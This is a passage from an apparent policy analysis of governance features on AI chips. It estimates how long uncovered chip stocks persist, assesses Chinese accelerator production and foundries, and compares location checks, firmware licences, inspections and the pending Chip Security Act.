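The stock of uncovered chips keeps growing while designers finish their work, so a delay of *L* months multiplies it by 2^(L/d), where *d* is the doubling time in months. With a 10-month doubling time, a 12-month delay multiplies the stock by 2.3 and a 48-month delay by about 28.

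| Stock doubles every | Growth per year | Time from the start to 90% coverage | Uncovered stock after a 12-month delay | Uncovered stock after a 48-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 23 months | 3.3 times as large | 116 times as large |
| 9 months | 2.5 times | 30 months | 2.5 times as large | 40 times as large |
| 10 months | 2.3 times | 33 months | 2.3 times as large | 28 times as large |
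| 12 months | 2 times | 40 months | 2 times as large | 16 times as large |
| 24 months | 1.4 times | 80 months | 1.4 times as large | 4 times as large |

The 9-month row is closest to current growth. The 7-month row matches Epoch AI's earlier estimate for all major designers since 2022, and the 10-month row matches the growth of NVIDIA's computing power between 2019 and 2024. AI 2027's older *Compute Forecast* projected slightly slower growth of 2.25 times a year, reaching 100 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027. The last two rows are hypothetical.

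For the 10-month row, the formula predicts that older chips would fall to a tenth of the stock after 33 months. In the Ampere example, NVIDIA's records show that the older chips' share was 11% after 33 months and 9% after 36.

At current growth, one to four years of design followed by 30 months of dilution means a total wait of 3.5 to 6.5 years, close to Petrie and Aarne's range. If the stock doubled only every two years, the total wait would be 7.7 to 10.7 years.

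Chips without the governance features will remain a large share of the total for longest if production grows quickly before a mandate takes effect and slowly afterwards. Petrie and Aarne point out that growth may not stay exponential after 2030, because AI would by then need a significant fraction of the world's electricity production, so a mandate that took effect in 2030 could come just as growth slowed.

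The formula also assumes that every new chip has the feature on the first day. If the covered share of sales instead rose steadily from zero to 100% over a year, current growth would leave about 64% more uncovered computing power than an immediate switch, as if the mandate had started six or seven months later. Stockpiling would add to this. Each quarter's purchases are about a fifth of the total stock, so if buyers brought forward one quarter's orders, the uncovered stock would rise by about 25%. TSMC's full order books limit how much they could stockpile.

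If some designers never add the feature, coverage will never reach 100%. NVIDIA accounted for 65.5% of the computing power in Voronoi's count for the end of 2025. If only NVIDIA complied and its share of sales stayed the same, coverage would level off at about two-thirds. Chips from foundries outside the mandate limit coverage in a similar way.

### A small share can be a large stock

Reaching 90% coverage would not reduce the number of uncovered chips. If work began now and the first covered chips arrived in a year, about 100 million H100-equivalents would lack the feature at that point, assuming current growth. Thirty months later, the world would have about a billion, so coverage would be 90%, but the same 100 million would still lack the feature. If design took four years, the uncovered stock would be about 1.6 billion at current growth, or 640 million if growth slowed immediately to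 one doubling a year.

For comparison, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 for all its research, training and services, which is less than 2% of 100 million.

Ampere's share of NVIDIA's installed computing power fell from 87% at the end of 2022 to 21% two years later, even though its total computing power rose by about a tenth, from 7.4 × 10²⁰ to 8.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second. Its share fell because newer chips added much more computing power without replacing the Ampere chips.

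The share is the better guide for an agreement meant to stop any party from racing ahead of the rest, because a developer limited to old chips would fall behind. The stock matters more for a rule that forbids any training run above a fixed size, because chips that could do such a run when the rule took effect could still do it years later. Koopmanschap and Barten add that the computing power needed for dangerous capabilities may fall over time, so old chips could become more useful to a violator.

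This is also the best reason to put the circuit into designs early, even if governments have not agreed on how to use it. An authoriser could grant every licence automatically until a law or treaty required otherwise. At current growth, adding the circuit a year earlier would cut the eventual stock of chips without it by a factor of 2.5. But owners would have to accept a working off-switch, and dependence on the authoriser, before anyone had settled the rules for using it.

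### How long chips last

The uncovered chips would eventually be retired. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, AI hardware generally lasts several years, but the exact lifespan is disputed. Epoch AI's totals do not account for retirements, because most of the stock was sold in the last two years and many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

For the same reason, retiring old chips does little at first to increase a mandate's coverage. Suppose every chip lasts exactly five years and the stock doubles every nine months. Most uncovered chips will have been sold shortly before the mandate starts, so about 84% of their computing power will still be running three years later, and about 60% after four years. The rest is retired during the fifth year. Retirement hardly changes the date when coverage reaches 90%, because owners will have retired only about a tenth of the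 uncovered stock by then.

In practice, chips do not all fail at five years, and those retired from one data centre are not necessarily destroyed. An owner short of electricity may replace working chips with newer ones that do more with the same power, then sell the old ones. The chips would then move from a large cloud company, which a regulator can find, to buyers the regulator may not know about. An agreement could require owners to report second-hand sales and to prove that they have destroyed scrapped chips.

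Older AI chips are already hard to trace. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), from an investment firm, counts 460,904 working Hopper GPUs in the clusters it tracks but only 41,208 A100s, which it calls a legacy fleet. The A100 belongs to the Ampere generation, and it would take more than a million A100s to supply the Ampere computing power that Epoch AI recorded at the end of 2024. The tracked clusters account for only a few percent of that generation, and the rest may be working, in storage or scrapped.

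### What old chips can still do

New chips are better suited to the largest training runs, because an older fleet needs more chips for the same amount of computing, and so has more power use, connections and breakdowns. Memory and the speed of the links between chips also matter, and a count of H100-equivalents leaves out both. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a generation stops being useful at the frontier within about four years of its successor's launch. These reasons make that plausible, at least for companies that can buy the successor, but a developer cut off from new chips would keep using its old ones.

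Existing chips can still do training runs that were at the frontier a few years ago. An H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations per second. If it averages 35% of that, a run of 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU AI Act, takes about 3,700 H100s for 90 days. The 10,000 chips that Petrie wants to keep from unauthorised users could do two such runs at once. Epoch AI calculates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of runs the size of GPT-4's at once.

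Old chips are better suited to running finished models than to training the largest new ones, because answering a request takes a handful of well-connected chips rather than a cluster. An owner might train a model on chips with governance features and then run copies on older chips that lack them, so a rule about how companies use models would need controls on the older chips too.

Chips without the feature may lose their share of agentic inference, which means running models through long tasks with many steps, faster than their share of raw computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity for agentic inference grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing power grew 2.6 times. If all of that growth came from new chips, capacity would double about every five and a half months, and chips with the feature would provide 90% of it after about 18 months rather than 30. Better software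 probably accounts for some of the growth, and old chips can benefit from that too.

Uncovered chips are easiest to deal with when their owners are large and known. The five largest owners keep most of the chips in data centres that are hard to hide, so inspectors or firmware could reach them without a new die. It is harder to deal with the roughly 22% that belonged to Chinese companies, smaller firms and unknown owners, and with the smuggled chips that no count includes. If that share held for an uncovered stock of 100 million H100-equivalents, those three groups would own about 22 million, more than all the AI computing power that Epoch AI counted as sold by the end of 2025.

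## Chips from foundries that do not take part

A foundry outside a mandate keeps adding uncovered chips for as long as it runs, whereas the number of chips made before the mandate stops growing once it takes effect. Outside foundries therefore limit the share of chips the mandate can cover, however long it is in force. In late 2026, that limit depends almost entirely on China.

### Who can make the dies

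Only a few companies can make a competitive accelerator die. The table lists these companies and the governments that could compel each one to refuse designs without a governance feature.

| Foundry | Home | Most advanced process in late 2026 | Who could bind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Taiwan, with a plant in Arizona | 3 nm in volume, 2 nm starting | Taiwan, and the US through export law |
| Samsung | South Korea | 2 nm | South Korea, and the US through export law |
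| Intel | United States | 2 nm class | The US directly |
| Rapidus | Japan | 2 nm prototypes, with volume production planned for 2027 | Japan, and the US through export law |
| SMIC | China | N+3, a 7 nm class process | China |
| Plants linked to Huawei | China | Lines comparable to SMIC's, starting up or under construction | China |

Under its export law, the United States claims authority over chips made abroad with American tools, and it used that authority in 2020 to stop TSMC from supplying Huawei. GlobalFoundries of the United States and UMC of Taiwan make chips only down to about 12 and 14 nanometres, which is enough for a weak accelerator. The American and Taiwanese governments could impose requirements on them.

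SMIC has much less to lose. Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* that China accounted for 90.8% of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 and the United States for 7.8%. Washington and its allies already deny SMIC extreme-ultraviolet machines, so the main pressure left is on other tools and maintenance. Eastland reported in December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Match Act to the annual defence bill. The act would tighten controls on chipmaking equipment and require US permission to service restricted machines in China.

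A US-led mandate could cover every advanced foundry outside China, and an international one would add little unless China joined. The Chinese foundry SMIC also makes inferior dies. According to Epoch AI, its N+3 process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half the density of the TSMC process that NVIDIA uses for Rubin. *Huawei Kirin 9030 shows SMIC's 7nm gains and ongoing efficiency gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a phone processor made on N+3 that is denser than its predecessors but well behind foreign rivals in efficiency.

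### How many accelerators China makes

Some published figures for Chinese output count logic dies and others count chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, contains two logic dies, so its die count is twice its chip count. The models also differ in computing power. The figures in ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* imply that a 910C equals about 0.77 of an H100 and the older 910B about 0.34. Epoch AI rates the Ascend 950, the 2026 model, at about half an H100. The 950 is weaker than the 910C on paper because Huawei cut each die from about 665 to 400 square millimetres, probably to get more working dies from each wafer.

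Four kinds of estimate are in circulation:

- McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, built two scenarios. The middle one takes the high end of public estimates for 2025 and assumes growth, and the high one doubles it.
- The research firm SemiAnalysis models production from dies and memory. The Decoder reports its figures for Huawei's shipments, which depend on more than 2.9 million stockpiled dies from TSMC.
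- Epoch AI works out how many chips each of Huawei's sources of memory could support and adds them up.
- RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* relays Bloomberg's account of Huawei's own plan. IEEE ComSoc notes that the company's projections include dies in inventory and internal estimates of yield, the share of dies that work.

The H100-equivalents in brackets are calculated from the rates above, except for Epoch AI's own figure for 2026. Where the mix of models is unclear, every chip is treated as a 910C, which gives an upper limit.

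| Estimate | 2025: chips (H100-equivalents) | 2026: chips (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department, relayed by McGuire | 200,000 (at most 150,000) | – |
| McGuire, middle scenario | 400,000 (310,000) | 1 million (640,000) |
| McGuire, high scenario | 800,000 (610,000) | 2 million (1.3 million) |
| SemiAnalysis, relayed by The Decoder | 805,000 (at most 620,000) | – |
| Epoch AI | 800,000 (at most 610,000) | 1.5 million (880,000) |
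| Huawei's plan, relayed by RCR Wireless | – | 600,000 of the 910C alone (460,000) |

The 2025 estimates differ by a factor of four. McGuire also attributes to SemiAnalysis an estimate of only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips for 2025, which reflects a memory shortage. That estimate is hard to reconcile with 805,000 and probably leaves out most of the foreign memory Huawei had stockpiled. Epoch AI's figure for 2026 is the best documented, and it matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expects to ship 1.5 million units.

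ChinaTalk counts about 1.2 million accelerators from nine Chinese companies other than Huawei. That is almost as many as Huawei's 1.25 million, but they supply only 204,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, against Huawei's 701,000. Tom's Hardware reports that Cambricon, one of the nine, aims to make 500,000 chips in 2026. If those chips perform as ChinaTalk estimates Cambricon's earlier products do, they would add about 130,000 H100-equivalents. If Huawei supplies about 80% of China's domestic computing power, as Epoch AI assumes, the country will make roughly 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026.

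Epoch AI expects NVIDIA alone to produce 23 million in the same year. If NVIDIA still makes two-thirds of world output, as it did at the end of 2025, the world total would be about 35 million and China's share about 3%.

### What limits output

Memory is the tightest limit on Huawei. Chinese firms bought about 13 million stacks of foreign HBM before American controls took effect, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. Of Huawei's estimated 1.5 million chips, only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Another 750,000 use slower memory that China makes in quantity and that suits AI work that depends least on moving data. The remaining 510,000 need stockpiled or smuggled HBM. That figure includes about 230,000 chips inferred from a smuggling estimate that Epoch AI calls highly speculative, because it treats unexplained revenue at two distributors as illegal sales.

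Observers disagree about whether SMIC's manufacturing capacity also limits China's production of AI chips. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, see capacity as a more immediate constraint than design skill. SemiAnalysis estimates that SMIC can make 60,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below in 2026, and that Ascend production needs at most 20,000 of them.

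A rough calculation supports SemiAnalysis in Huawei's case. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect density, about 35% of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, or around 50 per wafer. Huawei's 1.07 million Ascend 950s need two of these dies each. If one in five finished packages fails, making them would take about 4,400 wafers a month, or 7% of SMIC's advanced capacity. Real yields may be much worse, and phone processors are made on the same lines, so smaller designers could still run short of wafers even if Huawei does not.

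SMIC's equipment limits the quality of its chips as well as the quantity. Without extreme-ultraviolet machines, it has to print the finest layers in several passes, which slows production and raises costs. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese replacements for those machines until after 2030.

The three companies that dominate HBM production are all based in South Korea or the United States. Governments that run a foundry mandate would therefore benefit from controlling memory too, because every HBM stack that reaches Huawei can become part of an uncovered chip. That control will weaken as Chinese memory improves. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, was starting about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and SemiAnalysis expects 100,000 a month in 2028.

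Epoch AI estimates that Huawei would make only about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 using Chinese HBM alone, 1% of NVIDIA's output. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, the estimate rises to 12 to 18 million in 2030.

### Known foundries and hidden ones

SMIC is a foundry that would decline to take part. Its sites are public, it reports its revenue, and analysts can estimate its output, though only to within a factor of a few, so other governments can plan around it.

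A hidden foundry would be worse, because no estimate would include its chips. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that no covert factory can make frontier AI chips today, since it would be too large and complex to hide, and that this will probably remain true for several years. The small number of suppliers gives their argument some support. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) counts one to three companies at many steps in making AI chips, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls. Someone building a secret foundry would have to buy from suppliers that governments can watch, or develop the machines themselves.

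Koopmanschap and Barten concede that the argument weakens as dangerous AI systems need less computing power, because simpler and smaller factories would then be enough. They add that such a factory would still be easier to find than the data centre it supplied, and suggest tracking chipmaking equipment as well as chips.

One weakness they do not discuss is that a secret producer does not need frontier chips if it can make enough mediocre ones. With the yields assumed above, 1,000 wafers a month would produce about 240,000 chips of the Ascend 950's quality in a year, or 120,000 H100-equivalents. A secret standalone plant of that size would struggle because its engineers would have too little volume to learn how to raise yields. A known foundry could divert that many wafers far more easily. At SMIC, 1,000 wafers a month is less than 2% of advanced capacity, well within the error of any outside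 estimate. TSMC made its millions of dies for Huawei in publicly known plants.

Some plants are known to exist, but little else about them is clear. Geopolitechs, citing a 2025 *Financial Times* report, describes three factories for Huawei that could together exceed SMIC's output on comparable lines. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* counts two and says their ownership is unclear. Listing foundries by company name could miss these plants, so an agreement should list sites and equipment instead.

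### Coverage with a ceiling

The calculation of coverage over time assumed that every new chip has the governance feature. If participating foundries supply only a share *s* of new computing power, the covered share of the stock after *t* months is

*s* × (1 − 2^(−t/d)),

where *d* is the time in which the stock doubles. The part in brackets is the share of the stock that is new. With *s* at 90%, 90% of the stock new gives coverage of 81%. The table assumes a doubling time of nine months, close to current growth.

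| Months after the mandate starts | Share of the stock that is new | Coverage if 97% of new chips comply | Coverage if 90% comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 49% | 45% |
| 18 | 75% | 73% | 68% |
| 30 | 90% | 87% | 81% |
| 45 | 97% | 94% | 87% |

The 97% column reflects China's present share of output, and the 90% column is closer to Epoch AI's optimistic case for Chinese memory. If the rest of the world made no more in 2030 than it is on course to make in 2028, Huawei's 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents would be 7 to 11% of the total.

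If a stock of 100 million H100-equivalents without the feature grew tenfold in 30 months, and a tenth of the new chips came from foundries that do not take part, those foundries would add 90 million H100-equivalents that also lack it. Their chips would then become the larger problem as owners gradually retire the older ones.

These averages don't show who holds the chips. Suppose two countries have the same average coverage and a million uncovered H100-equivalents each. In the first, a thousand universities and small firms own a thousand each, and none could train a very large model alone. In the second, a single company or ministry controls all one million and can fill ten clusters of 100,000. Only the second country can break a limit on large training runs at will.

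A cluster of 100,000 H100s working at 35% of its peak speed performs about 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, 27 times the EU AI Act's threshold. Four of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared set a hard cap on training, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. The cluster would pass the two lower caps within days and the two higher ones in about eleven months. The same number of 910Cs would perform about 2.1 × 10²⁶ operations in 90 days based on the chip's paper speed, which is 77% of an H100's. The real total would probably be lower, because McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found the 910C about 60% as good as an H100 in use.

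Such pools are already forming. ChinaTalk estimated China's stock of domestically designed chips at 904,000 H100-equivalents (range 560,000 to 1.1 million), and output in 2026 should bring it to about 2 million. Inc. Russia reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, equal to about 80,000 H100s, in one data centre in Inner Mongolia.

A regulator should therefore publish both the covered share and the largest uncovered pool that one actor could assemble. For a treaty between states, all the uncovered chips in a country may count as one pool, because its government could order the owners to combine them.

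### Whether buyers would switch

A mandate could increase the number of chips without governance features by driving customers to foundries it does not cover. China is the only large test of this so far, and the result is hard to interpret.

After the Chinese regulator questioned NVIDIA in July 2025 over alleged back doors in the H20, China refused to let companies import the chip. McGuire, writing that December, called the refusal almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips, because China was so short of computing power. The United States then approved the better H200. Finance.ua's *Huawei готовится к доминированию на рынке ИИ-чипов Китая в 2026 году* reports that deliveries stalled over customs disputes and Washington's demands to control how buyers used the chips, while Chinese officials advised companies to buy domestic ones. By December 2026, according to Eastland, NVIDIA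 had stopped selling the H200 to China. McGuire's reading now looks doubtful, because Beijing would probably have accepted the H200 if it had only been bargaining for a better chip.

Huawei and NVIDIA each had about 40% of AI chip sales in China in 2025, according to the brokerage Bernstein, cited in ServerNews' *Huawei сравняла долю с NVIDIA на китайском рынке ИИ-чипов*. The year before, Huawei's share was a third of NVIDIA's. Bernstein expected NVIDIA's share to fall to 8% in 2026 if China could not buy the H200, and to 30 to 35% if it could.

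The regulator acted on suspicion alone, since nobody has shown that the H20 contained a back door. A published off-switch would make the regulator's case much easier to argue. But China also wants a domestic chip industry, and the US restricted sales several times in the same period, so fear of hidden controls may explain only a small part of the shift. A mandate would also drive away few of NVIDIA's remaining Chinese customers. The AI Overwatch Act, in the same defence bill as the Match Act, would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

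Buyers outside China could in theory choose Chinese chips too, but few are available to them at present. Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* quotes Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, as saying that the company has no plans for large-scale exports because demand at home exceeds supply. *US chip curb debate cannot stymie China's AI progress*, a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, predicts that tighter American controls will push Asian economies towards Chinese suppliers.

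Performance also discourages buyers from switching. Epoch AI compares NVIDIA's B300, at about $40,000, with Huawei's Ascend 950DT, for which it assumes a price of $20,000. The B300 does 3.4 times as much low-precision arithmetic per dollar, so a buyer who needs arithmetic would have to dislike the governance feature very much to switch. The two chips offer equal memory bandwidth per dollar, so for running finished models, which often depends on bandwidth, even a mild dislike of the feature might decide the purchase. Inc. Russia reports that Huawei has raised the 950DT's price by 60%. If Epoch AI's assumption predates the rise, the B300 offers more bandwidth per dollar too.

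Software is a further obstacle. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on site, could not complete a run and went back to NVIDIA. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training for at least the next few years whenever they can get them. ChinaTalk estimates that 452,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China and that Chinese companies rent about a million more abroad, together well above the domestic stock. The rental figure is very uncertain, ranging from 600,000 to 1.8 million.

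For the next two or three years, a mandate would probably lead few buyers outside China to switch to Chinese chips, because Huawei has none to spare for export. Government policy has already pushed buyers in China to switch. The risk of switching elsewhere grows after 2028 if Chinese memory production expands as planned, particularly among companies that run models rather than train them. A mandate that gave foreign customers a share in the authorising keys would reduce that risk.

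### What could bring Chinese foundries in

Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which only countries whose AI regulation meets an international standard could import the most advanced chips. The agreement would begin with a registry of chips, then add random audits, and require features on the chip only in a third phase. The offer would appeal most to a country that badly wants the chips. China needs them as much as ever, but its refusal of the H200 suggests that its government may no longer accept American hardware with conditions attached.

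Under **mutual inspection**, China would not have to trust foreign chips as much, but it would have to be more open. Three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include inspections of chip factories, and six include tracking of production. Inspectors at SMIC would see which machines it uses and how well they work, which is what American officials who enforce equipment controls most want to know. China is unlikely to admit inspectors while the governments sending them are tightening those controls. An agreement would probably have to freeze the controls or use inspectors who may report only wafer and chip counts.

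**Jointly designed circuits** would address the fear of back doors. Chinese and American engineers could agree on one published security block, which each side's foundries could lay out for their own process, and several countries could sign licences together. Ten thousand of Petrie's blocks would take about 3.5 square millimetres on SMIC's N+3, or 0.4% of an Ascend 950's silicon, so die space would not be an obstacle. Each side would still have to open samples of the other's chips, and a flaw in the shared design would expose both countries. Koopmanschap and Barten's tables do not list joint design as a separate measure for any of the eight proposals, so the idea needs more work than the other two.

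Two proposals include production limits. A cap on chips would reduce the number made without governance features even if SMIC never adopted such features, and inspectors could check it by counting wafers and memory stacks rather than examining circuits. Neither proposal lists factory inspections, although both track production. Both should add inspections, since a country could otherwise report that it had met its cap while diverting a few wafers in every hundred.

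Existing controls on equipment and memory already limit China's chip production without its consent, but they also give China a strong reason to build an independent supply chain, which would make a later agreement harder. Scher and Thiergart argue that export controls help verification by concentrating computing power in fewer countries, so that fewer governments have to take part. That argument holds as long as the excluded country stays far behind.

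### Whether the period of concentration is ending

Ansari argues that the period in which a few manufacturers dominate is ending, and that developing and deploying the circuits may take all the time that remains. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years. They are right about market share. By its specifications, NVIDIA's B300 does about seven times as much arithmetic as Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the ratio to reach about 17.5 in 2027 as NVIDIA moves to its Rubin chips. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to stay about four years behind until 2030. New competition from Intel, Samsung and Rapidus would not weaken control either, since all three are in countries that a US-led mandate could include.

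The evidence supports Ansari's warning better for absolute quantities. China, with 3% of world output in 2026, is already adding enough each year for ten clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents, and SMIC plans to grow. Tom's Hardware reports a target of 100,000 wafers a month at 7 and 5 nanometres within two years, and half a million by 2030. SemiAnalysis expects 80,000 in 2027. Huawei already stacks layers of logic in its 2026 phone processors to make up for its older process, and it plans to do the same in its Ascend accelerators from 2030. However, bonding two large, hot dies at high yield is much harder than bonding small, cool ones.

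Even if designers began work now, a mandate would have its full effect only between 2031 and 2033, and no one has published a careful forecast of Chinese output for those years. Western chips are also the best incentive other governments can offer China, and they will lose value as Huawei improves. Talks about Chinese foundries should therefore start well before tape-out, while China's requirements can still shape the circuit's design.

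## Choosing between the die, firmware, add-on hardware and outside checks

If a regulator decides in 2027 to require a governance circuit on the logic die, the first chips with one will probably not arrive until the end of 2030. Other measures could start sooner and cover chips already in data centres. They range from those that need the chipmaker's full cooperation to those that need almost none. Each works better against some opponents than others, so a regulator should first decide whom it wants to constrain.

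| Measure | Earliest use | Chips it reaches | Help needed from the chip's maker | Aim it suits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections and company records | Now | Any chip whose owner lets inspectors in | None | Checking samples and following up suspicions |
| Location software | Now, for some chips | Recent chips whose owners install it | Software and a list of genuine chips | Noticing that exported chips have gone missing |
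| Licences in firmware | About a year | New chips from the factory, and older ones if owners accept an update | Total, because only the maker can sign the firmware | Stopping chips that ordinary smugglers have taken |
| Enclosures and network cards added later | Perhaps two to three years | Chips in known data centres | Some, for fit and warranty | An agreement that arrives before new silicon |
| Separate monitoring equipment | Perhaps two to three years | Chips of any make in known data centres | Little | An agreement between rivals |
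| Security blocks on the die | End of 2028 at the very best, more likely 2030 | New designs only | Total, and the foundry's too | Chips that no inspector will ever visit |

The times for enclosures, network cards and monitoring equipment are guesses, because nobody appears to sell a version made for governance.

### Location checks on chips already in use

Recent chips need no new hardware for location checks, which time a chip's signed replies to trusted servers known as landmarks. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within five milliseconds of the request must have come from less than 750 kilometres away. China's Hainan island is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer a landmark in Singapore in under 13 milliseconds. Satellite positioning would be a worse choice because, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification”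 Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, attackers can fake the signals and data centre walls often block them.

A quick reply proves that the chip is close, but a slow one may only mean that the network is congested. The check therefore clears most honest owners cheaply, and a person can look at the rest. In September 2026, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reached a similar view. They found that timed pings and physical inspections were the two best methods and that pings were more cost-effective. They favour a ping system backed by a small number of inspections.

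Owners can also cheat inspections. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* points out that an owner can pass an audit by showing non-working replica servers while the real ones are elsewhere. Avellar (2026) warns in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that owners could stage a video inspection or fake the feed with AI. Inspectors should choose machines at random and have each one sign a fresh challenge while they watch.

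Avellar would use timing checks first and send an inspector or a camera when a reply looks wrong. The checks show little while chips are in a warehouse or on a ship, where many disappear. *A la caza del chip de IA* (El Español, 2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 US authorities arrested a man accused of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with paperwork for Malaysia and Singapore. A location check would have raised no alarm until someone noticed that the servers had never come online. Avellar also doubts that the Bureau of Industry and Security has the budget or technology to do all the checking, and suggests having exporters or accredited private auditors do much of it. The United States has no accreditation system for such auditors yet.

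NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence, introduced in December 2025 mainly to help data-centre managers monitor their machines, could do part of this work. The customer installs an open-source program on its servers, and the program sends readings to NVIDIA's cloud service. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool supports Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips, but that only the last two can also prove cryptographically that they are genuine. The proof depends on a digital certificate that NVIDIA puts into the chip during manufacture, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), which relays an account in The Register.

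In November 2026 NVIDIA began requiring some cloud companies to use the tool. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relayed a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in the region had to enrol to get official partner status, which brings preferred access to scarce chips. On 30 November NVIDIA announced a wider requirement for neoclouds, which are cloud companies that specialise in AI computing, outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the requirement applies to some of these companies and that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. NVIDIA also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery. It gave no date for the requirement, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it disclosed no penalties for customers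 who do not comply.

Even if all 100,000 GPUs were B300s, worth about 3.5 H100s each, they would amount to 350,000 H100-equivalents, less than 1% of the roughly 40 million in the world in September. Smugglers have probably moved more than that to China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000.

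A smuggler will not install NVIDIA's monitoring software, and Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that NVIDIA cannot use it to switch a chip off. A chip's failure to report is informative only if someone keeps a list of the chips that should be reporting. With such a list, NVIDIA could see which customer had lost its chips and refuse to sell it more. That would worry a cloud company that needs next year's chips, but not a shell company set up to place one order.

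The check also depends on the chip's identity key staying secret. *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, suggests recognising each GPU by its physical differences instead. The method re-identified up to 100% of GPUs in small-scale tests, but a regulator would need to know how often it confuses two chips among millions.

### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would legally require checks of this kind for exported chips. Eight members of the House of Representatives introduced it on 15 May 2025 (Reuters, *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling*, 2025), and Senator Tom Cotton introduced a Senate version the same month. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill on 26 March 2026. Senators later put a companion version into their annual defence bill, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And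 AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations*.

On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include the Act in the final defence package. Eastland reported this from unnamed sources, when Congress had neither published the package nor voted on it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

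The committee's version is the best available guide to the contents of the Chip Security Act. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a critique by a reader with no legal training, quotes the main clauses. Each covered chip must have a "chip security mechanism" when it leaves the United States or changes hands abroad. The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, and periodic visits to the customer's site also qualify. The Commerce Department chooses the mechanism, but it must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law, so it could not require a circuit that nobody has yet made.

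| Duty of the Commerce Department | Deadline in the May 2025 version | Deadline in the March 2026 committee version | Latest date if the president signs on 31 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Require a security mechanism on covered exports | 180 days | 1 year | End of 2027 |
| Set rules for reporting diversion and tampering | 180 days | 1 year | End of 2027 |
| Finish an assessment of enhanced mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years | End of 2028 |
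| Require enhanced mechanisms, if appropriate | Mandatory | Optional, within 2 years of the assessment | End of 2030 |

Eastland's sources said the changes to the bills in the final negotiations were minimal, but those changes could still include a different deadline.

The committee version does not require new silicon. Commerce could end up requiring it through its power to require enhanced mechanisms, but it may decide not to use that power. A chip that sells in volume from the end of 2030 would tape out around the end of 2029, and its engineers would start work around the end of 2027. If Commerce took the full two years for its assessment, that design would already be well advanced by the time the assessment was finished. If Commerce wants the option of a circuit on the die, it should complete the assessment during 2027.

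The Act would also not cover chips that stay in the United States, and it would cover chips already abroad only if they changed hands. Rehman's other main complaint is that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors arrive. Commerce could fix that in its own rules.

### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". NVIDIA's representatives seem to have been more confident in private. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the Act, told MIT Technology Review that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which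 relays the interview, adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

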